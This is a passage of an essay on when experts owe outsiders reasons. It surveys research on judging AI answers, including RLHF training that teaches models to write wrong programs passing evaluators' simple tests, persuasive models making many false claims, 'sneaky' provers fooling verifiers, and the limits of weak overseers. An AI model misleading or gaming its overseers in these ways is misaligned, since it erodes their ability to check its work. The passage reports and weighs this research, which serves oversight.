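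Nguyen's argument also matters most where an expert's judgement was better than the rule that replaced it, but often the rule is at least as good. Since the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1954, researchers in many fields have found that simple formulas predict about as well as experienced professionals, and sometimes better. The paediatrician may be no more accurate than the official list. Finding out would require comparing her decisions with the list's, which takes the sort of record-keeping that O'Neill says takes doctors away from their patients.

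### Reasons that outsiders do not feel

Nguyen's other argument, which doesn't depend on expertise, starts from the claim that some reasons are available only to members of a particular community, often because they have lived through the same things. Outsiders either can't understand these *intimate reasons* or understand the words without feeling how much the reasons matter. Members act on these reasons, but if they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they must use terms that outsiders accept, so they will be tempted to hide their real reasons or stop acting on them.

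Nguyen saw something like this at a university that had set up a support programme for LGBTQ+ students and staffed it with members of that community and their allies. The staff wanted to create spaces only LGBTQ+ students could enter. Administrators understood the proposal but gave more weight to the objection that it was discriminatory. So the university had hired the staff for what their experience would help them notice, and then judged their proposal by the standards of people without that experience.

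This was a loss if the staff were right, but the story doesn't show that they were. Any group can claim that outsiders fail to understand it. A police force might say that only officers who have faced violence can judge how much force was necessary. Rawls made much the same objection to people who want the state to enforce their beliefs as true. Nguyen would reply by looking at who has power over whom, since he supports close scrutiny of the powerful and worries most about vulnerable groups that answer to a hostile or indifferent public. On this view, the police should face closer scrutiny than the support programme. Other institutions are harder to place, such as a hospital department that has power over its patients but answers to managers who understand little of its work.

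### A Go master explains a move

The board game Go shows how a demand for reasons could mislead even honest people. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, combined two methods. It searched through sequences of moves, which anyone can read afterwards, and it used a neural network to estimate how promising each position was. The network's estimates came from an enormous number of earlier games, and tracing any one estimate back to them is extremely hard. Human masters seem to work similarly. They can read out some sequences move by move, but they also have a feeling for good positions that they can't explain.

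A master who may play only the moves he can justify to a beginner will play worse, because he has to ignore much of what he has learned.

The beginner may not learn much either. Suppose the master feels that a move is good and, when the beginner presses him for reasons, shows three ways the game could continue that all turn out well. He picked those three because they support the move. They may convince the beginner, but they don't faithfully explain why the master rated the move so highly.

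Now suppose the beginner finds a mistake in one of the three. If the master gives up the move, he discards a judgement formed over thousands of games because of a weak argument that he thought up afterwards. A rough calculation shows how much the mistake should matter. Suppose his feeling about such moves is right 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. If he would produce a faulty continuation as often for a good move as for a bad one, the mistake is no evidence against the move, and the odds stay at 9 to 1. If he would do so twice as often for a bad move, the odds fall to 9 to 2, or about 82 percent, and he should probably still play it.

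Expert judgment is easier to check without reasons in Go than in most fields. A beginner who doubts a program's move can suggest another and let the program play both sides from there. If his move keeps losing, he has good evidence against it, even if he still doesn't know what was wrong with it. A master's past results are also easy to look up. An adviser with a strong feeling about what pensions will cost in forty years can offer neither kind of evidence, and if she also declines to give reasons, her audience has very little basis for judging her advice.

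### Right actions that nobody should defend

The most radical version of this view holds that some right decisions should have no public defence. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian philosopher, judged actions by how much happiness they produce for everyone. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly, and that it seemed best to keep this doctrine fairly secret too. Philosophers call the idea *esoteric morality*.

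Suppose an official controls the queue for a scarce drug and sees that one patient will die because of a quirk in the rules. She could save him by quietly moving him up, and the others would wait a day longer. But if she did it openly, hundreds of people would demand exceptions and the queue would collapse. On Sidgwick's view, she may move him up only if it stays secret.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They accept that anyone who judges actions by their consequences must allow for cases like this. They also think allowing for them helps to explain why people disapprove of some actions that consequentialism recommends. Whether an action is right is a separate question from whether anyone should praise or recommend it, because praise has consequences of its own.

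Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He meant a society in which an elite knows the true theory and everyone else lives by simpler rules that the elite finds useful. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that one official with a secret isn't a ruling class. But the people in her queue are still like the governed, because she has decided what they may know about how she treats them. Her secrecy also violates Rawls's publicity condition, which requires the full justification to be available to anyone who wants it.

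Secrecy also makes it harder for the official to discover her mistakes. She may be wrong about the quirk in the rules, or about how many others have the same claim, and the people who could correct her are the ones she is keeping the secret from. Even if she is right, she has not justified her decision to them, since they have no reason to accept something they don't know about. Sidgwick thought that such puzzles would disappear in a society made up only of enlightened utilitarians, but officials today don't work in such a society.

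### The case for suspicion

Jeremy Bentham, an earlier utilitarian, wanted officials to work in full view, and wrote that in framing laws "suspicion cannot possibly be carried to too high a pitch". Nguyen quotes this and agrees that Bentham gives good reason for openness in politics. He says that openness also exposes real bias and corruption among experts, but he wants people to notice its drawbacks.

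Whether experts should have to give public reasons depends on how often they abuse their freedom and how often a good decision has no defence that outsiders would accept. Suppose an arts officer awards 200 grants a year, ten of them to undeserving friends at a cost of £10,000 each. If having to justify every grant in public stopped him from favouring friends, it would save £100,000. If he could not defend 19 of his 190 honest grants, and replaced them with safer ones worth £4,000 less each, it would also lose £76,000, so the requirement would be worth having. If he favoured only five friends a year, and still could not defend a tenth of his honest grants, it would save £50,000 and lose about £78,000.

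Nguyen admits that outsiders find it very hard to tell corruption from the pursuit of something subtle, because both look like decisions without a good explanation. This is probably the most serious objection to the view, since people with the worst reasons benefit most from being allowed to withhold them. An officer who funds his friends, for example, has every reason to say that his taste is hard to put into words.

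Public reasons also help honest people find their mistakes. An argument is *legible* if its author sets it out so that an outsider can follow the reasoning and find fault with it. One engineer might call a bridge unsafe because three of its twelve main welds have cracked, and cracked welds of this type usually fail within five years. Another might say only that the bridge is unsafe in his professional judgement. A councillor who reads the first report can ask for photographs, point out that workmen replaced one of those welds in the spring, or accept the count but question the five-year estimate. She may also remember that the bridge across town has the same welds. She can only believe or disbelieve the second report. To dispute it, she has to guess at the engineer's reasons and answer each guess, and he can always say that he had a different reason.

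The first engineer's report has the virtue of being easy to argue with, but he could still be wrong. Critics will also find more to attack in it than in his colleague's report. An engineer who wants to avoid criticism will therefore write a vague report, much as the head teachers O'Neill describes write vague references.

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) applies a similar distinction to the risks of advanced AI. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release a system, or allow its release, while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but they may well go ahead if the problem is obscure or hard to understand. Solving only the visible problems could then do harm by bringing the release forward and leaving less time for the hidden ones. Wei Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it.

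This supports part of Nguyen's diagnosis, since it describes decision-makers who neglect what they can't follow. But Nguyen mostly asks overseers to trust experts more, while Wei Dai wants experts to make themselves understood. One reader replied that leaders can ignore a problem even when they see it. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. One case hardly shows that visible problems never delay anything. The same reader asked for examples, suspecting that researchers had neglected many obscure problems for good reason, and Wei Dai later published a list. An outsider who hears that experts have overlooked something important is in much the same position as the public with the arts officer, but she can at least examine the list.

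### Judging results instead of reasons

One apparent compromise is to let experts decide however they like and then judge them by their results. Nguyen agrees that this intrudes less than demanding a reason for each decision, and it works well when outsiders can recognise success. A council can see that an engineer's bridges stay up, for example, without following her thinking.

In other fields somebody has to choose the measure of success, and choosing it well may take the expertise the public lacks. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the US State Department's reports on how well countries deal with sex trafficking. The reports counted arrests and convictions. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict and so appear to be failing.

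Nguyen would often prefer the public to set a broad goal, such as a good education, and let experts work out what that involves. He makes an exception where the experts know no more about the goal than anyone else. The developers of a program like COMPAS must choose between ideas of fairness when they decide, for example, whether it should consider a defendant's income. Their training in machine learning doesn't qualify them to make that choice for everyone, so he thinks the case for openness is stronger in such cases.

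### Review by people who understand the work

O'Neill proposes "intelligent accountability", in which professionals give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it. The paediatrician would discuss her admissions with other paediatricians, who would know what she meant by a baby that didn't look right. Nguyen also thinks review by fellow experts does the least harm, because they are the least likely to misunderstand. Some harm would remain, since even departments in the same field differ in their specialities and habits.

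The public then has to trust the reviewers. Regulators sometimes come to side with the companies they regulate, often because they hope to work for them later. A legislator who thinks all philosophy is worthless will not change his mind when one philosophy department praises another. Experts can also share a prejudice. Nguyen says that philosophers used to hire largely by an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", and that this kept the profession dominated by white men. Only simple numbers, which any outsider could read, exposed the pattern. Reviewers from other philosophy departments might well have missed it, because they had learned the same intuitions.

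Nguyen therefore wants the bluntest form of public scrutiny to be used only occasionally. Each year, an auditor could check 20 of the arts officer's 200 files, chosen at random. If ten grants had gone to friends, the sample would have about a two in three chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would not need any taste in art, because she would be checking whether the officer knew the artist. The officer could make the other 180 grants without preparing a public defence of each, although he wouldn't know in advance which files would be checked.

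### Saying where a judgement comes from

An expert who can't explain a judgement can still admit this and describe the experience behind it. A Go player might say that he can't show why a move is good, but that he has played at national level for ten years. The paediatrician might say that she has examined 8,000 babies and that this one looks like those who turned out to be seriously ill. Neither has made up an argument, so nobody will waste time refuting one or wrongly reject the judgement because the argument failed.

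This is a request for trust, and how far it is justified depends on the expert's experience. The paediatrician usually learned within days which babies were ill, so she had thousands of chances to correct her impressions. A parole officer who has interviewed 8,000 prisoners never finds out whether he was wrong about the ones he kept in prison. Both experts can cite thousands of cases, so an audience should ask how each one found out about mistakes.

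People can also abuse this kind of openness by falling back on long experience when their argument fails, or by insisting that critics answer the argument when their track record is poor. Making a definite prediction makes this harder. If the paediatrician writes down which babies she expects to get worse, including some whom the official list would send home, her colleagues can compare her notes with what happens. After a few hundred babies, they would have a fair idea of whether her predictions were better than the list's, even if she still couldn't say what she had seen.

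## Whether people can tell a correct answer from a convincing one

The four views rest on different guesses about how well an audience can judge what it hears. Giving people reasons protects them if they usually notice bad arguments, but otherwise it mostly helps whoever argues best. Only experiments can show how often people notice bad arguments.

Experimenters usually choose questions whose answers they know, so that they can count how often people accept correct answers and how often people accept wrong ones. If people accept 90 percent of both, their acceptance is no evidence that an answer is right.

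### Empty reasons at a copying machine

People often cite a study of queue-jumping as evidence that audiences barely listen to reasons. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reported three field experiments, the most famous at copying machines in a New York university. According to the news site Silicon Canals, researchers asked 120 adults whether they could copy some pages first. Some researchers gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and others said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone who uses a copier.

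When the researcher had fewer pages than the person at the machine, 60 percent agreed if given no reason, 94 percent if told the researcher was in a rush, and 93 percent if given an empty reason. When the researcher had more pages, the figures were 24, 42 and 24 percent.

The empty reason worked only when the favour was small. When agreeing meant a longer wait, only a real reason made people more likely to agree. This seems fairly sensible, since saving half a minute is hardly worth the effort of judging someone's reason.

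The famous comparison also rests on very few people. The percentages for small favours fit groups of about 15, which would mean that nine people agreed when given no reason and 14 agreed when given the empty one. If the empty reason made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 8 percent of the time.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, revisited Langer's copying-machine experiment. In her first study, people were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt ill, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Her next two studies did not reproduce Langer's result. A post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of Langer's original paper, 55 of them from 2023, and found recent articles that still mentioned it without expressing doubt.

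We would learn little about decisions reached by calculation even from a solid result in the copier experiment, because the participants were deciding whether to do a favour and were not asked whether a claim was true.

### Training on approval

Overseers who approve or reject an AI system's answers have to judge whether claims are true. Developers often train language models on such judgements by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate some of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Like any training on approval, this can reward wrong answers that sound right.

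In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the work of language models on two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers about stories and had three minutes for each. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could run their own tests.

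The training made the answers more convincing but hardly more often correct. The judges' approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two versions of the story task and by 14.3 points in programming. Their error rate in programming also rose, from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. In one version of the story task it rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance.

The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as before, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Afterwards, some of its wrong programs passed every test that a student wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on testing.

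This makes a student's approval weaker evidence that a program is correct. The students approved 29.6 percent of wrong programs before the training and 47.9 percent after it. Suppose that half the programs were correct and that the students approved 80 percent of the correct ones both times. Then 73 percent of the programs they approved would have been correct before the training, but only 63 percent after it.

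Later work has undermined part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiments. They found that the reward model in the story task was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases this was too little to settle the question, so the model had very little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

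Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. This time the training raised the share of correct answers from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They also printed a reply from Wen's team, who said that many developers cut texts short in training and that real judges seldom have time to check a long source. Both points are reasonable, but the original paper presented its methods as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation.

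The programming result has held up better. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect. The result comes from ten students and a small model that is several generations old. It suggests that training on approval can make wrong answers harder to catch, but it can't show how often this happens with current systems.

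### Many claims, true and false

Experiments on persuasion have used far more people and more capable models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Another model then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

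The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted people's views 27 percent more than telling models simply to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of its claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 percent under the others. When the researchers selected replies for persuasiveness, accuracy also fell slightly in the models that became clearly more persuasive.

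When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the results don't show that lies persuade better than the truth. The models seem to have persuaded people by making a lot of claims, and to have got more of them wrong in the process. There is little sign that the false claims made them less persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Members of the public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a debater or a model, then rated their agreement again. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about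 a non-political topic did, and the models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap but did not close it. A model normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to a debater's length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

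Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in how much people changed their views, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent. People seem to have had almost no idea which claims were false. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

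These experiments give reason to doubt that an unaided audience will filter out falsehoods. A planner who answered every objection at a public meeting with ten figures would probably win over the residents, whether or not the figures were right. But the participants had come to discuss a policy, not to check claims. Opinions on a policy also can't be scored as right or wrong, so someone who changed her mind after hearing thirty claims, most of them true, may have had good reason to.

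The effects mostly faded, but that would not help a meeting that votes the same evening. Among people recontacted five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Explanations shown beside the advice

An adviser can also mislead people without trying to persuade them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. The workers received advice from a program that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the advice and the program's confidence level, while others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most affected the advice.

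People and the program sometimes did better together than either did alone, but the explanations did not increase this benefit. The explanations made people more likely to accept the program's advice whether it was right or wrong. Researchers call following advice that one should have rejected *over-reliance*.

An average score can hide over-reliance on a program's advice. Suppose a program advises a caseworker on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80. Without explanations, she follows it in 60 of those 80 cases and in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she decides 70 cases correctly. With explanations, she follows it in 68 of the 80 and in 18 of the 20, and again decides 70 correctly. But she now catches only two of the program's mistakes instead of ten, so the explanations have made her a much worse safeguard, if that is what her employer wants her to be.

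Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the 2021 study, later proposed a general explanation of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice, and that describing how the program reached its answer is not enough. Suppose a program says which exit to take from a maze. If it also draws the path, the drawing works as a certificate, because anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. But if a program highlights the word "bitter" in a beer review, the worker still has to read the review to find out whether the drinker likes bitter beer.

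Fok and Weld also think that for most tasks, no explanation makes an answer easy to verify. If they are right, the view that people are owed reasons is somewhat harder to defend, because reasons people can understand but not check might only make them more trusting.

The claim that explanations help when they let people verify an answer is plausible, but it could become impossible to refute. Whenever an explanation fails to help, someone can say afterwards that it didn't allow verification. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to measure in advance how long each explanation takes to check, then see whether the ones that are quick to check reduce over-reliance.

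### Help from a critic

An audience might be better at telling a correct answer from a convincing one if someone else looked for the mistakes. In the theory of debate, a capable opponent does this, and several teams have tested the idea with people or models as judges.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after the debates, compared with 60 percent without any help. Model judges were right 76 percent of the time after the debates, compared with 48 percent without help.

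The debaters in this experiment could quote from the story, so they may have helped mainly by supplying evidence that the judges lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that the benefit shrinks when judges can see the text. They also cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used only models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. They found smaller benefits, and mixed results when the judge already had all the information.

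The gap in ability between judge and debater matters too. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games, including debate, in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. They estimated that at this gap, oversight would succeed about 52 percent of the time in debate and 9 to 14 percent in the other games, even with the best chain of intermediate-strength overseers. The rates fell further as the overseen system grew stronger.

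Elasky and colleagues used models in every role to study when a critic helps a judge that can already see the whole problem. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting separately as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge sometimes received only the proposer's output.

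They scored the judges in a way that gives no credit for approving everything. For each kind of verdict, "correct" or "wrong", they calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but didn't. They then averaged the two scores. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, it is right 70 percent of the time. But it scores 140/170, or 0.82, for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", so its average is only 0.41.

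The table gives the change in this score, in percentage points, when the judge also heard from the critic. The last two columns, based on a review of the transcripts, show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked something for itself. The ranges cover shorter and longer versions of each exchange.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
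|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, although the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The changes in the other two could easily be due to chance. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two. Those judges had been checking most solutions, but they largely stopped once a critic was added and summarised its opinion instead. They were deciding whether to believe the critic, much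 as people seem to do with an explanation they can't verify.

The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, which the successful judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A critic can point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. One such criticism gave most of the benefit. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In the programming tasks, a second adviser who also argued for its own solution could not replace a critic.

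Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also cite two earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped human evaluators find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the models sometimes invented problems. If a single critique provides most of the benefit for human audiences too, a council might learn more from paying one independent engineer to look for faults than from holding a long public debate.

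### Training answers to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this with school mathematics problems. They repeated a cycle of three steps:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
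3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, become training material for the next verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues then gave solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As the training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, so an answer that is legible to a small model can also be legible to a person. But they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training also left the prover solving fewer problems than one rewarded only for being correct.

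Unlike the training Wen and colleagues studied, this training does not reward a helpful prover for a convincing wrong answer. The verifier also keeps learning from attempts to fool it. But both safeguards require someone to know which solutions are correct, which is easy in school mathematics and usually impossible for a forecast of pension costs.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a similar arrangement without any training. The prover, a model, gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims that the verifier, also a model, can examine separately. The verifier questions the weakest claim and continues until it accepts the answer, rejects it or runs out of turns. In a test with graduate-level science questions, the verifier accepted 77 percent of the answers unchanged, and 84 percent of these were right. The remaining answers were right about 30 percentage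 points less often.

The method failed on some harder questions. With weaker pairs of models, the answers the verifier accepted were sometimes no more accurate than those it rejected, and sometimes less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues conclude that these questions were too hard for the verifier. They could tell because they had the correct answers. Someone who had only the verifier's decisions would have seen the usual mix of acceptances and rejections.

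### From code to public policy

The judges were people in the experiments by Langer, Wen, Bansal and both of Hackenburg's teams, and in parts of Khan's and Kirchner's. Kenton, Engels, Elasky and Sedoc used only models. So most of the recent evidence on when a critic helps comes from models, which may judge quite differently from people at a public meeting. A model has no personal stake in the decision, as a parent does when a school's starting time is about to change, but it also can't call a friend who knows about buses or think about the question for a week.

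The tasks also differ in how quickly a judge can check a criticism. A judge can immediately test a critic's claim that a program fails when the input is zero, but may have to wait a year for evidence that new school starting times make it harder for parents who work shifts to keep their jobs, and people may then disagree about the cause. Critics should still be useful for finding errors in a policy that can be checked quickly, such as an outdated population figure or an incorrect sum. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate could break a vague judgement into smaller claims that can be checked this way, but say their experiments don't show this.

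It would also be hard to know when to rely on a critic. Elasky and colleagues advise checking first whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers. For code, this check requires a set of problems and their tests. Policy questions often have no such set, so an audience would have to choose its critic by track record or reputation, which raises the same difficulties as choosing an expert.

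An experiment could settle a good deal of this by using policy questions that have answers nobody has published yet. Researchers regularly run trials of job training or reading lessons and take months to report the results. Suppose an AI adviser, trained to win approval, predicted the outcome of many such trials and argued for its predictions, and the experimenters selected cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. They could then assign members of the public and local officials at random to five groups:

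- One group would see only the prediction.
- Another would also see a plain explanation.
- A third would see the explanation and one independent critique.
- A fourth would watch a full debate.
- The last would get the explanation and some evidence to check for themselves, such as early figures from the trial.

The experimenters would count how often each group accepted correct and wrong predictions, and note who checked anything. They could repeat the experiment with weaker and stronger advisers to see how much the gap in ability matters.

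If people without help accept half of the wrong predictions, the experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 40 percent. Adding an equal number of judgements of correct predictions brings the total to about 3,900 across all groups. This is feasible, since the 2026 persuasion experiments involved nearly 19,000 conversations. But judgements of the same prediction are not independent, so the experimenters would also need many unpublished trials, which might be harder to find than participants.

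The case for giving people reasons would be much stronger if a single critique made them reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, provided that someone supplied the critic. The explanations in the 2021 study made people accept more predictions, whether correct or wrong. If every kind of help had that effect, an audience would do better to focus on choosing whom to trust.

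## Whether a machine-checked proof that nobody can follow justifies its conclusion

If people are bad at noticing convincing mistakes, it would help to have a check that doesn't depend on how convincing an argument seems. In mathematics, a computer can now test every step of a proof, even one too long for anyone to read, and reject it if a single step fails. Mathematics is also the clearest place to ask whether such a check justifies anything, because disagreement about values hardly enters. The number of colours a map needs doesn't involve competing interests, as the school timetable did for parents in Boston.

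### The four colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that he could colour a map of the English counties with four colours so that no two neighbours matched, and wondered whether four were enough for every map. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof that no map needs five colours. They supposed that some maps do and looked at the smallest such map, the one with the fewest regions. It cannot contain a region with exactly three neighbours. If it did, one could merge that region into a neighbour, colour the resulting map with four colours because it is smaller, separate the region again, and give it a colour that its three neighbours had not used. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed, largely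 by hand, that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that it could contain none of them, so no such map exists. The computer's arguments were like the one about three neighbours, but with far more colourings to try.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He thought that a mathematical proof has three features:

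- It is *convincing*, meaning that it persuades rational people who work through it.
- It is *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can go through all of it and check it.
- It is *formalisable*, meaning that someone could write it out as a chain of steps in formal logic.

Appel and Haken's proof had convinced most mathematicians, but nobody could survey the computer's part of it. Tymoczko argued that this left a gap in the proof, which Appel and Haken had filled with a well-designed experiment. They ran a program, read its output, and inferred from the machine's reliability that the missing steps existed. He concluded that calling the result a theorem changes the meaning of "theorem".

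Tymoczko also imagined a Martian genius called Simon. At first the other Martians check Simon's proofs, but later his arguments become too long for them to check, and they start to accept results because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought people had better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians had that Simon was, but he counted both as appeals to authority.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability is a fact about readers, which comes in degrees and varies from person to person. A proof that a student can't follow is still a proof, and Teller saw no reason why one that professors can't follow should be different. Other critics pointed out that mathematicians had always divided proofs into cases, and that Appel and Haken simply used a great many cases.

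Teller seems to be right about the word "proof". But Tymoczko was also right that mathematicians who accepted the theorem were relying on evidence about a machine, and such evidence can be good or bad. He was less convincing in treating a human reader as the safer judge. Kempe's proof was short and surveyable but wrong. In 1981 a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a significant error in the part of Appel and Haken's proof that they had done by hand. They later corrected it.

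### Referees who ran out of energy

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. Johannes Kepler had suggested in 1611 that nobody can pack equal balls more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the space. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who spent years on it. They reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but that they could not certify all the computer calculations and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

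Few public decisions are made with 99 percent certainty, but Hales was dissatisfied with it because the referees could not become more confident by doing more work. He therefore started a project to write out the whole proof for *proof assistants*, programs that check mathematical arguments step by step. The project took until 2014 and revealed errors in the published text, which he and his colleagues repaired. Georges Gonthier had already done the same for the four colour theorem by 2005, starting from a later proof that needed only 633 arrangements. He proved inside a proof assistant that his program was correct, where Appel and Haken had trusted theirs. This removed most of the reliance on experiment that Tymoczko had objected to.

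A proof from 2016 is even further beyond what a person could survey. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the two smaller numbers add up to the square of the largest. They asked whether every whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

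The certificate for the possible half is a list of 7,824 colours, which a laptop can check almost at once. For the impossible half, the researchers had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with more than 2,300 digits. They split the problem into about a million cases, and a computer with 800 processors worked on it for two days. The proof filled 200 terabytes. Someone who read 1,000 characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to finish it. Other computer scientists later confirmed the result with a checking program that they had proved correct in a proof assistant.

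Mathematicians have very good grounds for believing that 7,825 is the limit, but as far as anyone knows there is no reason why it is that number. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, wrote in 1994 that the quarrel over the four colour theorem came from people wanting to understand why it was true, which the computer had not helped them do, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was true.

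### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is the proof assistant behind most of the recent results. Checking a proof in it takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement to be proved in Lean's own language.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, usually calling on small helper programs that fill in routine steps.
3. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary steps.
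4. A small program called the *kernel* tests each step against fixed rules of logic, and rejects the whole proof if any step breaks them.

Suppose the statement is that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. The definition might be that a number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The proof is that (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). The proof checker's kernel confirms that the two sides are equal and that the right-hand side fits the definition of an even number.

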